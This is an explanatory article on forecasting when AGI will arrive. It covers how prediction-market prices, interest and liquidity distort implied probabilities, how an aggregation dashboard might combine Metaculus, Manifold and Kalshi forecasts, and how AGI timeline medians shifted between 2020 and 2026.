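Kalshi traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell a contract, and the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the "spread". *Designing Prediction Markets* gives an example of a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker buys "yes" at $0.60 and sells it at $0.65, keeping five cents each time one person sells to it and another buys. The market's probability is then between 60% and 65%, and a site that shows one figure has picked a point in that range or used the last trade.

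Each contract gives only one point on the cumulative probability curve, so anyone who wants a date from a single contract has to assume the shape of the rest. A price of $0.45 for an event before 2030 is consistent with a median of early 2031, if traders expect the event soon after the deadline, or 2045, if they think missing the deadline would mean a serious obstacle. Contracts with different deadlines would narrow this range.

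### When money is locked up for years

Suppose a trader believes an event has a 60% chance of happening within three years. The winning contract pays $1 at the end of that time, and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. One dollar in three years is worth 1/1.04³, or about $0.89, today. A "yes" contract is therefore worth 0.60 × $0.89, or about $0.53, and a "no" contract is worth 0.40 × $0.89, or about $0.36.

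The trader will buy "yes" only below $0.53 and "no" only below $0.36, when "yes" costs more than about $0.64. At any price in between, they do better by leaving their money where it is, even if the price is several cents away from their own estimate of the probability.

A reader sees the price and wants to infer the belief behind it. If "yes" costs $0.58, this trader would stay out of the market with any belief from about 53% to 65%. The gap between price and belief can be proportionally larger for unlikely events. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance would not bet against it until "yes" cost more than $0.20, so an unlikely event can stay overpriced for years.

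Kalshi reduces the problem by paying interest on open positions as well as cash. It announced the scheme in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, with a rate of 4.05% tied to American interest rates. By December 2026 it was paying 3.5%. Its traders give up only the difference between Kalshi's rate and what they could earn elsewhere. The table shows the effect for a trader who puts the probability at 60%, assuming rates stay the same and the contract's price stays near what the trader paid.

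| Time until payout | Return elsewhere | Interest on the position | "Yes" prices that attract no trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4% | None | $0.53 to $0.64 |
| 3 years | 4% | 3.5% | $0.59 to $0.61 |
| 3 years | 8% | 3.5% | $0.52 to $0.65 |
| 10 years | 4% | None | $0.41 to $0.73 |
| 10 years | 4% | 3.5% | $0.56 to $0.63 |

The interest shrinks the range in the original example from eleven cents to about two. But Kalshi pays it only to eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250, and can change the rate at any time. The third row may also be the most realistic for this subject, because someone who expects AI to advance quickly probably compares the contract with shares in AI companies, where they hope to earn much more than 4%.

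The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* offers two other replies. One is that traders can sell early. A trader who buys at $0.50 may be able to sell at $0.80 after ten years of evidence supporting the bet, long before the contract pays out. This works only if the evidence arrives gradually, as it does for AI, where new models and test results appear every few weeks. The reply is therefore stronger for AI than for a question such as who will win the presidential election in 2100.

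The other reply is for the market to hold everyone's stakes in an index fund, but few people would then do careful research for so small a gain. In the column's calculation, if shares rise by 5% a year, an investor has 131 times the original stake after a century, and correcting a 5% error in a market's price raises that to only 138 times.

Manifold traders can't earn bank interest on their play money, but they can bet it on questions that settle next week instead of tying it up in a market that lasts until 2049.

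### When few people trade

A small market can show a precise number that only a handful of people have examined. Manifold's copy of Barnett's question had 23 traders in April 2026. One purchase can also move the price a long way even in a market with a very high volume of past trades. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* explains that earlier trades lock up shares between past buyers, so a new trader needs someone, or the automated market maker, willing to trade now.

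Manifold responds by subsidising the liquidity pool. Part of the subsidy comes from the fee for creating a market, and users or Manifold can add more. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool* describes how people once abused this by adding a subsidy, making their prediction and then withdrawing the subsidy. Manifold now keeps the money and adds it to the pool slowly at random times. With a larger pool, a careless trade moves the price less, and a well-informed trader can buy more shares before the price catches up. Manifold adds money for each new trader in yes-or-no markets, but not in markets with several answers, the type that gives a full probability distribution over dates.

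Kalshi relies on professional market makers instead. When it began paying interest, it named the trading firm Susquehanna as one of them and advertised positions of up to $100 million in its election market. These firms earn money from the spread between buying and selling prices, so they have more to gain in a market with millions of trades than in a contract on a Turing test. When few people trade, the spread widens and the price becomes a less precise estimate.

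### When nobody agrees on the result

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complained that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He was writing about forecasting questions in general, but AGI questions are especially vulnerable to this problem because people have argued for years about what the term means.

Metaculus administrators can clarify a question while it is open, though they try to avoid changes that would hurt people who have already forecast. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to resolve them, and it may replace members who are no longer available. If a source of evidence disappears, Metaculus looks for an equivalent. It can also annul a question whose wording doesn't fit what happened.

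Each remedy has a drawback. When Metaculus loosened the exam condition for "general AI", the existing forecasts were for the harder version. Those forecasts can stay in the combined forecast until the forecasters update them or Metaculus withdraws them.

Manifold can settle a yes-or-no market at a percentage when neither answer is clearly right. In an example from Manifold's *Market details*, a market resolves at 30%, so 100 "no" shares pay 70 units and 100 "yes" shares would pay 30. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but a price of 0.30 can then reflect traders who expect a partial resolution as well as traders who think the event is unlikely. Under Kalshi's contract on the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, the people running the bet settle any dispute over what counts as a pass.

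### When the event comes early, or money stops mattering

People who bet "yes" may be paid as soon as the event happens, while those who bet "no" usually have to wait for the deadline. Suppose that in the three-year example the event, if it happens, comes halfway through on average. If the position earns no interest, "yes" is then worth about $0.57 instead of $0.53, because the earlier payout makes up for part of the interest lost by waiting. "No" is still worth $0.36.

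A more unusual problem is that the payout may be worth little to the winner. If AI became able to do all paid work, some people think money might lose most of its importance, because goods would be extremely cheap or because people would no longer control the economy. A trader who expects this has less reason to buy "yes", even if they are sure the event is coming. Suppose they put the probability at 60%, but think that in a quarter of the cases where the event happens, the dollar will be useless to them. Their "yes" contract is worth about $0.40 to them instead of $0.53. A "no" contract keeps its value, so the market price can settle well below the probability such traders assign to the event.

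Selling early again partly solves the problem, since a trader can take a profit while money is still useful. Metaculus avoids the financial problem because its forecasters don't have to stake anything, though they might not care about their scores in such a world either. The dashboard's questions also reduce the problem because they set a low bar. An AI could pass a Turing test years before it transformed the economy, and the winners could spend their money as usual. The distortion would be much larger in a market on AI surpassing people at all economically relevant work.

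## How an aggregation site combines its sources

The AGI Timelines Dashboard combines three full probability curves from Metaculus, a set of yearly prices from Manifold and a single probability from Kalshi into one curve. *Timeline*, an online list of AGI predictions, cautions that the combined curve is not based on a single clean definition of AGI.

The inputs and the result are public. Goodheart Labs doesn't appear to have documented the steps that connect them.

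| Step | What is public | What appears to be undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the forecasts | The platforms and the five questions | How often the site reads them, and what happens when a question closes |
| Turning each forecast into a curve | The form in which each platform reports its forecast | How one Kalshi price becomes a curve, and how the site spreads Manifold's "2049 or later" over actual years |
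| Weighting | Nothing | Whether each question, each platform or each forecaster counts equally |
| Combining the curves | The median and the 80% interval | The formula |

Each gap leaves room for a different date or interval from the same five forecasts.

### Turning one probability into a curve

If the Kalshi contract costs $0.40 on 1 January 2027, a site might treat this as a 40% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. The simplest way to extend that estimate to other dates is to assume that the chance of a pass is the same every year, in this case about 16%. The probability of a pass within *t* years is then 1 − 0.6^(*t*/3), which reaches 50% in early 2031 and 90% in 2040.

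The site could instead use the shape of another forecast. If it keeps the 40% and spreads the other 60% over later years in the same proportions as the invented curve in the first section, the median is still early 2031, but the curve doesn't reach 90% until 2047. Both methods start from the same price, so the seven-year gap between their upper ends comes entirely from the site's assumption.

A third option is to use Kalshi's price only for 2029. This can make the combined curve fall from one year to the next, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. If the other four sources average 45% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2030, and Kalshi's price is $0.80, the average of all five is 52% for 2029, but the average without Kalshi is 50% for 2030.

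Epoch AI's 2023 review had a similar problem with the forecast of Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to the last two figures and ignored the first. The curve reached 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030, much sooner than "more than 10% by 2036" would suggest. Epoch AI warned that the fit would miss important parts of Karnofsky's view.

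With enough forecasts, such errors can largely cancel out. Tom Adamczewski tested this in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), using the 2023 round of ESPAI, in which each researcher gave three points on a curve. Earlier analyses had fitted a type of curve that usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But he found that curves passing exactly through every point barely changed the combined result, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The dashboard has five inputs rather than thousands, so one badly fitted curve matters much more.

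### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every source has a curve, a site can combine the curves in two basic ways. A mixture averages the probabilities for each year. If *F*₁(*t*) is the chance that the first source gives to the event happening by year *t*, and *w*₁ is that source's weight, the combined chance is

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + …

Quantile averaging works in the other direction. It averages the years at which the sources reach the same probability. If *Q*₁(*p*) is the year when the first source's curve reaches probability *p*, the combined year is

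*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*p*) + …

In both formulas the weights add up to 1. Here are two invented sources with equal weights.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Source B | 2029 | 2034 | 2060 |
| Quantile averaging | 2028 | 2031 | 2046 |
| Mixture | 2027 | 2031 | 2053 |

The quantile averages are midpoints. Halfway between 2028 and 2034 is 2031, and halfway between 2032 and 2060 is 2046. The mixture takes more work because it needs each source's probability in the same year. Straight lines between the known points give a fair approximation. In 2030, source A is at 70% and source B at 18%, which averages 44%. In 2031 they are at 80% and 26%, which averages 53%, so the mixture reaches 50% late in 2030, or 2031 to the nearest year. The mixture's upper end depends almost entirely on source B. If source A has reached 100% by then, the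 average reaches 90% when source B reaches 80%, in about 2053.

The medians are the same, but the 80% interval is 26 years wide for the mixture and 18 for the quantile average. Quantile averaging always gives an interval whose width is the average of the sources' widths, here 5 and 31 years. In a mixture, disagreement between the sources also adds uncertainty.

The choice between quantile averaging and a mixture matters most when sources are confident and far apart. If one forecaster is nearly sure that an event will happen between 2028 and 2030, and another is nearly sure that it will happen between 2048 and 2050, quantile averaging gives an interval of 2038 to 2040, when both forecasters think the event is almost impossible. A mixture keeps both possibilities, but its cumulative probability stays at about 50% from 2030 to 2048, so its median could be almost any year in between.

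A mixture therefore makes more sense when the sources rest on rival theories and only one can be right. Quantile averaging works better when the sources are rough estimates of the same thing, and one forecaster tends to be a few years too early and another a few years too late.

The dashboard's interval in May 2026 was 16 years wide, but what that width measures depends on the formula used to combine the sources. Under quantile averaging, it is the uncertainty of a typical input, whereas under a mixture, some of it comes from gaps between the inputs, such as the six years between Metaculus's "weakly general AI" and "general AI" dates in October 2025. The formula also determines whether it matters that Manifold's last answer doesn't show how traders would divide the years after 2049. A mixture can reach 90% in 2043 without that information, but quantile averaging requires the year when Manifold's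 own curve reaches 90%, which the market may not provide.

### Choosing the weights

"Equal weights" on the dashboard could apply to questions or to platforms, and the two differ because three of the five inputs come from Metaculus. Weighting platforms equally, rather than questions, cuts Metaculus's share of the result from 60% to 33%. It also raises the combined share of the three questions on Turing tests from 60% to 78%, and cuts the share of "general AI", the only question that includes any physical work, from 20% to 11%.

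The judged weights in Epoch AI's review were averages of ratings from eight staff members, which varied widely, from 0.14 to 0.83 for Cotra's "biological anchors" model. When the five models are combined, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is roughly two-thirds using the weights of the person who rated Cotra's model 0.83, but about one-third using those of the person who rated it 0.14, which puts the median in the next century. Equal weights would also put the median after 2100, compared with 2089 for the staff average.

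Epoch AI used a mixture for these models because they start from different assumptions, and each model's weight represents the chance that its assumptions are right. Quantile averaging would have given one model too much influence. That model, which extrapolates from the number of past insights in AI research, had a median after the year 3000. Even with a weight of only 0.03, it would have made the combined median at least 28 years later than if its median had matched Cotra's.

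For the forecasts based on human judgement, Epoch AI used a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% is odds of 4. With two equally weighted forecasts, the method multiplies their odds and takes the square root. This gives extreme forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. In an example from Adamczewski, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. If the second forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

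That is an advantage only if the forecaster had good reason for such a low number. A single forecast of 0% or 100% also overrides all the others. In the worked example, source A reaches 100% well before source B, and from then on the combined probability would be 100%, even while source B still gives a 20% chance that the event hasn't happened.

Some forecasters also move the combined probability further from 50%, a step known as extremizing. The usual argument is that each person knows something the others don't, and leans towards 50% because of what they don't know. Averaging preserves this caution, even though the group knows more than any one member. A simple version of extremizing raises the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, so 90% becomes about 96% and 10% becomes about 4%, while 50% doesn't change.

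Extremizing the mixture in the worked example would leave its median at 2031 but move the upper end of its interval from 2053 to 2042. The site's forecast would look much more certain with no new information behind it.

Extremizing seems to help with some short-term questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built from language models. The models hedged too much, giving perhaps 60% to events whose true chance was 85%, and a simple extremizing correction made the forecasts considerably more accurate. The researchers could measure the improvement because their questions had known answers. No one has a set of resolved AGI questions on which to choose the right power, and nothing suggests that Metaculus forecasters hedge in the same way as language models.

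The same research gives a reason to doubt elaborate weighting schemes. When Alur and colleagues had a language model evaluate several forecasts and produce a final number, it did substantially worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A second model helped only when it was used to look up facts on which the forecasts disagreed. People may be better judges than that model was, but a site that doesn't weight its sources equally should at least publish the weights it uses.

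The AI Futures Project also sets weights by judgment, but for a narrower purpose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much AI progress the "Automated Coder" milestone requires, using three methods based on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up software engineers, and AI revenue. Each author chose weights for the methods, which the paper combines in one model. All three methods concern the same event, even if a reader disagrees with the weights.

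### How AI Impacts' re-analysis changed a survey's headline

ESPAI shows how much such choices can change a well-known result. AI Impacts had averaged the probabilities from the researchers' curves and reported the HLMI and FAOL questions separately. Adamczewski instead took the median of the probabilities and pooled the answers to both questions, weighting the questions equally.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
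|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(AI Impacts' published median for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than the figure in Adamczewski's comparison.)

Pooling explains most of the headline date's change from 2047 to 2073, because using the median barely moves the 50% date for either question alone. The median's effect shows up in the last column. Adding the FAOL forecasts should make every date later than HLMI's, but the pooled 80% date is seven years earlier because the median limits the influence of people who think the event is centuries away.

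Averaging the researchers' years was not a realistic option because a few people entered enormous numbers. Asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely, the median respondent answered 70, while the mean answer was about 784,000. Adamczewski chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities, but had very low confidence that it was better than averaging probabilities.

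A median has its own weakness, because a few people can change it greatly when opinion is polarised. When asked about FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. If 51 out of 100 people are near zero and 49 are near 100%, the median is near zero. If two of the 51 switched to near 100%, the median would rise to nearly 100%, while the average would rise only from about 49% to 51%.

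The dashboard would have a related problem if it took the median of its five inputs, because the result would always be the third-highest probability, however far the other four were from it. The "General AI" date is usually the latest of the Metaculus dates, so bad news about robots could push that date back another ten years without changing the combined date.

Adamczewski mainly recommended against summarizing the survey as a single year. The preferred short summary is that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) but probable by 2103 (80%). Even this summary leaves out most of the disagreement. A quarter of the respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

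### When the sources forecast different events

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL forecasts belong in one number because they are answers to two wordings of one question, rather than forecasts of different events. On this view, the gap of more than 60 years between the answers is an inconsistency in the respondents. AI Impacts already pooled other answers that depended on wording. Half the researchers gave a probability for a set year, and the other half gave a year for a set probability.

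Another, more practical argument is that people will repeat a single headline however a survey reports its results, and will pick the one they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

This defence is much weaker for the dashboard. Someone can consistently expect an AI to pass a Turing test in 2028 and to assemble a model Ferrari in 2035. Averaging those dates corrects no mistake and gives 2031 or 2032, when the forecaster expects neither event.

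The combined curve is then not a forecast of any single event. In a mixture, its value for a given year is the share of the list, by weight, that forecasters expect to have happened by then. If the dashboard uses a mixture, its median of 2031 means that forecasters expected half of the list of tests, by weight, to be finished by 2031, not that they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

Combining forecasts of different events also changes what the interval means. Suppose everybody knows that one event will happen in 2028 and another in 2040. An equal mixture of the two forecasts jumps to 50% in 2028 and to 100% in 2040, so its 80% interval spans those twelve years even though nobody is uncertain about either date. Quantile averaging gives exactly 2034, a year in which neither event happens.

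Blending also discards information that is useful for forecasting when AI will surpass humans at all economically relevant work. Each input can serve as a rough lower bound on that date (see the section on resolution criteria), and the latest input is the tightest bound. In February 2026, according to *Timeline*, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was November 2033. The combined forecast that May was 2031, a looser bound because it averaged in events that are easier to achieve.

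### Whether a blend can still track change

A defender could accept all this and still find the dashboard useful. A consumer price index blends the prices of bread, rent and haircuts, but it shows whether prices are rising. A blend of AI questions might likewise show whether forecasters are becoming more or less optimistic, even if its value at any one time means little.

This works only if the list and the weights stay the same, but the AGI questions are designed to end. In October 2025, a site that averaged the medians of the three Metaculus questions (August 2027, May 2029 and October 2033) would have shown a date of about April 2030. If an AI then met the conditions for "weakly general AI" and the site dropped that question, the average of the other two would be the middle of 2031. The combined date would move more than a year later even though AI had reached a milestone.

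Keeping the finished question avoids that jump but distorts the combined curve in another way. If five inputs have equal weight, a finished question held at 100% adds 20 percentage points to every future year, so the other four need to average only 37.5% for the curve to reach 50%. Once the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is over, the site will also have to remove the Kalshi contract or keep it at zero or 100%.

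News about one question can also look like news about AI in general. If a company built a system that mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* and the median for "weakly general AI" moved three years earlier, the average of five medians would move about seven months earlier, even if the outlook for paid work hadn't changed. A change in resolution criteria, like the one Metaculus made to the exam condition for "general AI", could shift the average in the same way.

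The defence therefore holds over a few weeks or months, while the list is unchanged, and it works best when all the inputs move in the same direction. A reader has to look at the separate inputs to know whether they do, and after that has little need for the blend.

Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, a better-documented blend on a related subject, tracks whether society would be prepared if AGI arrived in 2030. Its eight questions came from a workshop at The Curve, a November 2024 event, where participants chose what they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI. The page lists the questions, their weights and how far the index moved that week, so readers can trace a change to its cause and object to the weights. Because the index is a score rather than a date, it is harder to mistake for a forecast of one event.

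Another proposal is to agree on a definition first. *We need Git for AI Timelines* suggests tracking forecasts the way programmers use Git software to record every change to their files. Each forecaster would keep a file with a probability distribution for an agreed milestone and give a written reason for every update. Anyone could then recompute the combined date by a different method, or see whether it moved because of new evidence or because a new forecaster joined.

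### Counting old and new predictions together

AIMultiple's collection adds a further difficulty because its predictions were made years apart. The version that Live Science covered had roughly 8,600 predictions, dating from 2009 to 2023. An opinion from 2009 stays the same when a new model appears, and a platform can't withdraw it for being out of date.

In an invented example, a site has 6,000 old predictions, spread evenly from 2035 to 2075, and 4,000 new ones, spread evenly from 2027 to 2037. The median is 2055 for the old group and 2032 for the new one. The median of all 10,000 is late 2041, later than any of the new predictions and earlier than most of the old ones.

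The combined median also barely changes in response to news. If all 4,000 current forecasters moved their dates five years later, the median would move by about three months, because their new predictions would still be near or below the middle and the old predictions would still determine where it was.

Counting predictions also weights the sources, because larger surveys contribute more predictions. In a pool of 10,000, a survey the size of ESPAI's 2023 round would supply 28% of the predictions, while all 18 individuals on AIMultiple's list would together supply less than 0.2%. Someone who answered surveys in 2016 and 2023 could count twice. Predictions of AGI in years that have already passed would still pull the median earlier, even though they were wrong.

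In May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* covered 8,590 predictions and reported that current surveys of AI researchers pointed to about 2040. By November 2026, it covered 10,000 predictions and its headline estimate was the late 2020s to early 2030s. The extra 1,410 predictions can't account for much of that difference. Even if they all gave very early dates, the median of the whole collection would move only from the 50th to the 42nd percentile of the old predictions. Unless Dilmegani also replaced many older entries, the headline estimate probably changed because it is no longer based on the researcher surveys that pointed to about 2040.

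## What the combined dates show and how they have moved

The Metaculus median for "general AI" was April 2030 in February 2025 and November 2030 in July 2026, a difference of only seven months. Between those two readings, it moved out to late 2033 and then back.

The table below lists each reading with its question. Most of the figures come from Metaculus or from stored copies of its pages. 80,000 Hours is the source for 2020, and The Decoder's July 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the two oldest readings for "weakly general AI". The dashboard's figure comes from *Timeline*, one person's web page.

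| When read | Question | Median | Range | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Metaculus, "general AI" | About 2070 | | 50 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus, "general AI" | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, "general AI" | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, "general AI" | October 2033 | | 8 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus, "general AI" | November 2033 | | 8 |
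| 15 March 2026 | Metaculus, "general AI" | September 2032 | | 6½ |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, "general AI" | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4 |
| Mid-2022 | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | October 2042 | | 20 |
| July 2023 | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | January 2026 | | 2½ |
| December 2024 | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 2 |
| December 2025 | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | October 2027 | | 2 |
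| July 2026 | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 1 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, long Turing test | May 2029 | | 3½ |
| 23 May 2026 | AGI Timelines Dashboard, five questions combined | 2031 | 2027 to 2043 | 5 |

The Metaculus ranges run from the 25% date to the 75% date, while the dashboard's is the wider 80% interval.

The 2020 figure is rougher than the others because 80,000 Hours calls it a median in the text and a mean in a chart caption. When a forecast includes many late dates, the mean can be much later than the median. The December 2024 median, 1 January 2032, is less ambiguous, but a writer can report it as 2032 or as a 50% chance by the end of 2031, so two sites that differ by a year may have copied the same number.

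The median also doesn't show how much the spread has narrowed. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the median moved only 14 months earlier and the 25% date moved eight months later. The largest change was that forecasters mostly gave up on very late dates, which moved the 75% date six and a half years earlier, from April 2043 to October 2036. The range covering the middle half of the probability shrank from almost 16 years to less than nine.

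A few newcomers may have caused one of the sharpest moves. The median on Metaculus's "general AI" question fell by 21 months between the December 2024 copy, which had 1,437 forecasters, and the February 2025 copy, which had 1,499. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 54 or so of the 1,499 carry half the total. The 62 people who joined could therefore have moved the date a long way even if none of the earlier 1,437 had changed their minds.

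### Two questions that people confuse

The Decoder promised "human-like AI by 2026" in a headline. The date, January 2026, came from Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question, which requires a system to do well on a chatbot test, a set of pronoun puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. The article mentions that Metaculus has two AGI forecasts, but it describes the weaker system as able to do everything a typical college graduate can easily do, which is far more than those four tests require.

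This mistake makes AGI look years closer than Metaculus forecasters think it is. The medians for the two questions were five years apart in December 2024, six in October 2025 and a little over three in July 2026.

Even a correct date can mislead if it is given without the question and the probability. A summary table by 80,000 Hours lists 2027 as the Metaculus date as of January 2025, under a heading that identifies it as the year by which forecasters gave "general AI" a 25% chance. In July 2026 the median for "weakly general AI" was also in 2027. A reader who sees only the Metaculus date of 2027 can't tell whether it means a 25% chance of general AI or a 50% chance of the easier "weakly general AI".

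Readers can't rely on the web address to tell the two questions apart either. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appears both in the address of the "general AI" question and in an address for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The safest check is to open the question and see whether its criteria mention the model car.

Another weakness of the "weakly general" date as a headline is that it has kept moving later. In July 2023 forecasters gave the event a 50% chance by January 2026. By July 2026 the median had moved 20 months later, to September 2027. Throughout those three years, the median forecast has put the event between one and two and a half years away. AI improved enormously over the same period, so the delay is probably due more to the question's odd conditions, such as the limit on practice at *Montezuma's Revenge*, than to slow progress.

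### Why the dates fell, rose and fell again

Metaculus doesn't require forecasters to explain themselves, so any account of why the median moved is partly guesswork. The timing of the moves provides some evidence, as do the reasons given by people who publish forecasts under their own names.

The forecast dates moved earlier after 2020, following a series of language models that could do things their predecessors couldn't. The Decoder reports that the date for "weakly general AI" moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A better language model can meet two of that question's four conditions, the pronoun puzzles and the mathematics exam, without any new kind of machine, so it makes sense that this date moved so quickly.

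By early 2025 a new method had raised expectations further. Companies were using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. In this method, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's o1 scored 70% on a set of PhD-level science questions in late 2024, about the same as people with doctorates in the subject. OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, three months later. The "general AI" median reached its low of April 2030 in February 2025, soon after these results.

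The date moved later again during 2025. *Timeline* reports that it went from July 2031 to November 2033 in late 2025. Metaculus already showed October 2033 in October 2025, so most of that shift must have happened before then. 80,000 Hours describes a two-year shift over the year to February 2026, but the shift from the low point in February 2025 was three and a half years.

Some of the rise would have happened as time passed, even if no forecaster had changed their mind. In the February 2025 curve, a quarter of the probability lay in the 20 months before October 2026. If it was spread evenly, about 10% of the total had expired by October 2025. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest moves the median to the point where the old curve reached 55%. That point is November 2031 on a straight line between the known points, and probably a little sooner on a realistic curve. So the passage of time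 could account for at most about a year and a half of the increase, and the rest must have come from forecasters changing their views.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one forecaster lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The forecaster had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast. It wasn't, and most of the remaining ways to reach full automation in time required a breakthrough well above the trend. Full automation by then would probably require an AI that could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and even that might not be enough. The forecaster also saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033, since a year of steady progress made the trend easier to believe, but thought the disappointing news outweighed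 it.

The median date moved about three years earlier between February and July 2026. Longterm Wiki's copy from 15 March shows it at September 2032, so most of the shift came after that. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too risky to release to the general public. 80,000 Hours describes Mythos as significantly ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks.

Coding ability was also growing faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon on coding, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks doubled every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four. Over two years, the earlier rate gives an 11-fold increase and the current rate a 64-fold increase. In October,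 Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that forecasters of almost every kind had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

A better coding agent can't by itself meet the "general AI" question's condition about the model car. Forecasters may have expected AI to speed up robotics, or reacted to the general mood and paid little attention to the conditions, but the median alone doesn't show which.

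### Following the same people over time

A combined median can change because new people join. FutureSearch's chart avoids this problem by showing forecasters individually, and it has the same three phases as Metaculus. From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasters moved their dates earlier, with a few exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

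The direction in which the forecasts moved is more informative than the dates themselves. The forecasters use somewhat different definitions, so a three-year gap between two of them may mean little. But each presumably keeps roughly the same definition from one forecast to the next, so when nearly all of them move the same way within a few months, new evidence about AI is a better explanation than a change in definitions. However, they read one another's work, and Metaculus is one of the forecasters on the chart, so the changes are not 15 independent reactions to the evidence.

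The chart rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four dates. A forecast from January 2026, for example, can appear under "late 2025". The rounding makes the overall pattern easier to see, but it prevents readers from matching a change in someone's forecast to a particular model release.

The chart's author warns that in any series of forecasts, a careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. If someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 and is sure they will say 2031 after seeing next month's models, they already have a reason to say 2031 today. Five years of forecasts that mostly moved earlier suggest that many people reacted too slowly. But the dates moved later in 2025, so assuming the trend will continue isn't safe either. Someone who noticed the pattern in February 2025 and moved their date to well before 2030 would have seen others move theirs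 later for the rest of the year.

### The AI Futures Project in April and August

The AI Futures Project publishes more of its reasoning than any aggregation site, so readers can see which judgments moved its dates. Its main milestone in the spring and summer was the "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

| Forecaster | Median in early 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 80% interval in August |
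|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and the newest models continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. The update also cites the rapid growth in spending on AI coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

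Kokotajlo's forecast also changed partly because he lowered his requirements for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the task length to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of the 18-month change in his median may have come from his new opinion about what the milestone requires. The medians for TED-AI, the project's top-expert milestone, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

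By August the project preferred a method based on "coding uplift" to one based on time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the method, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

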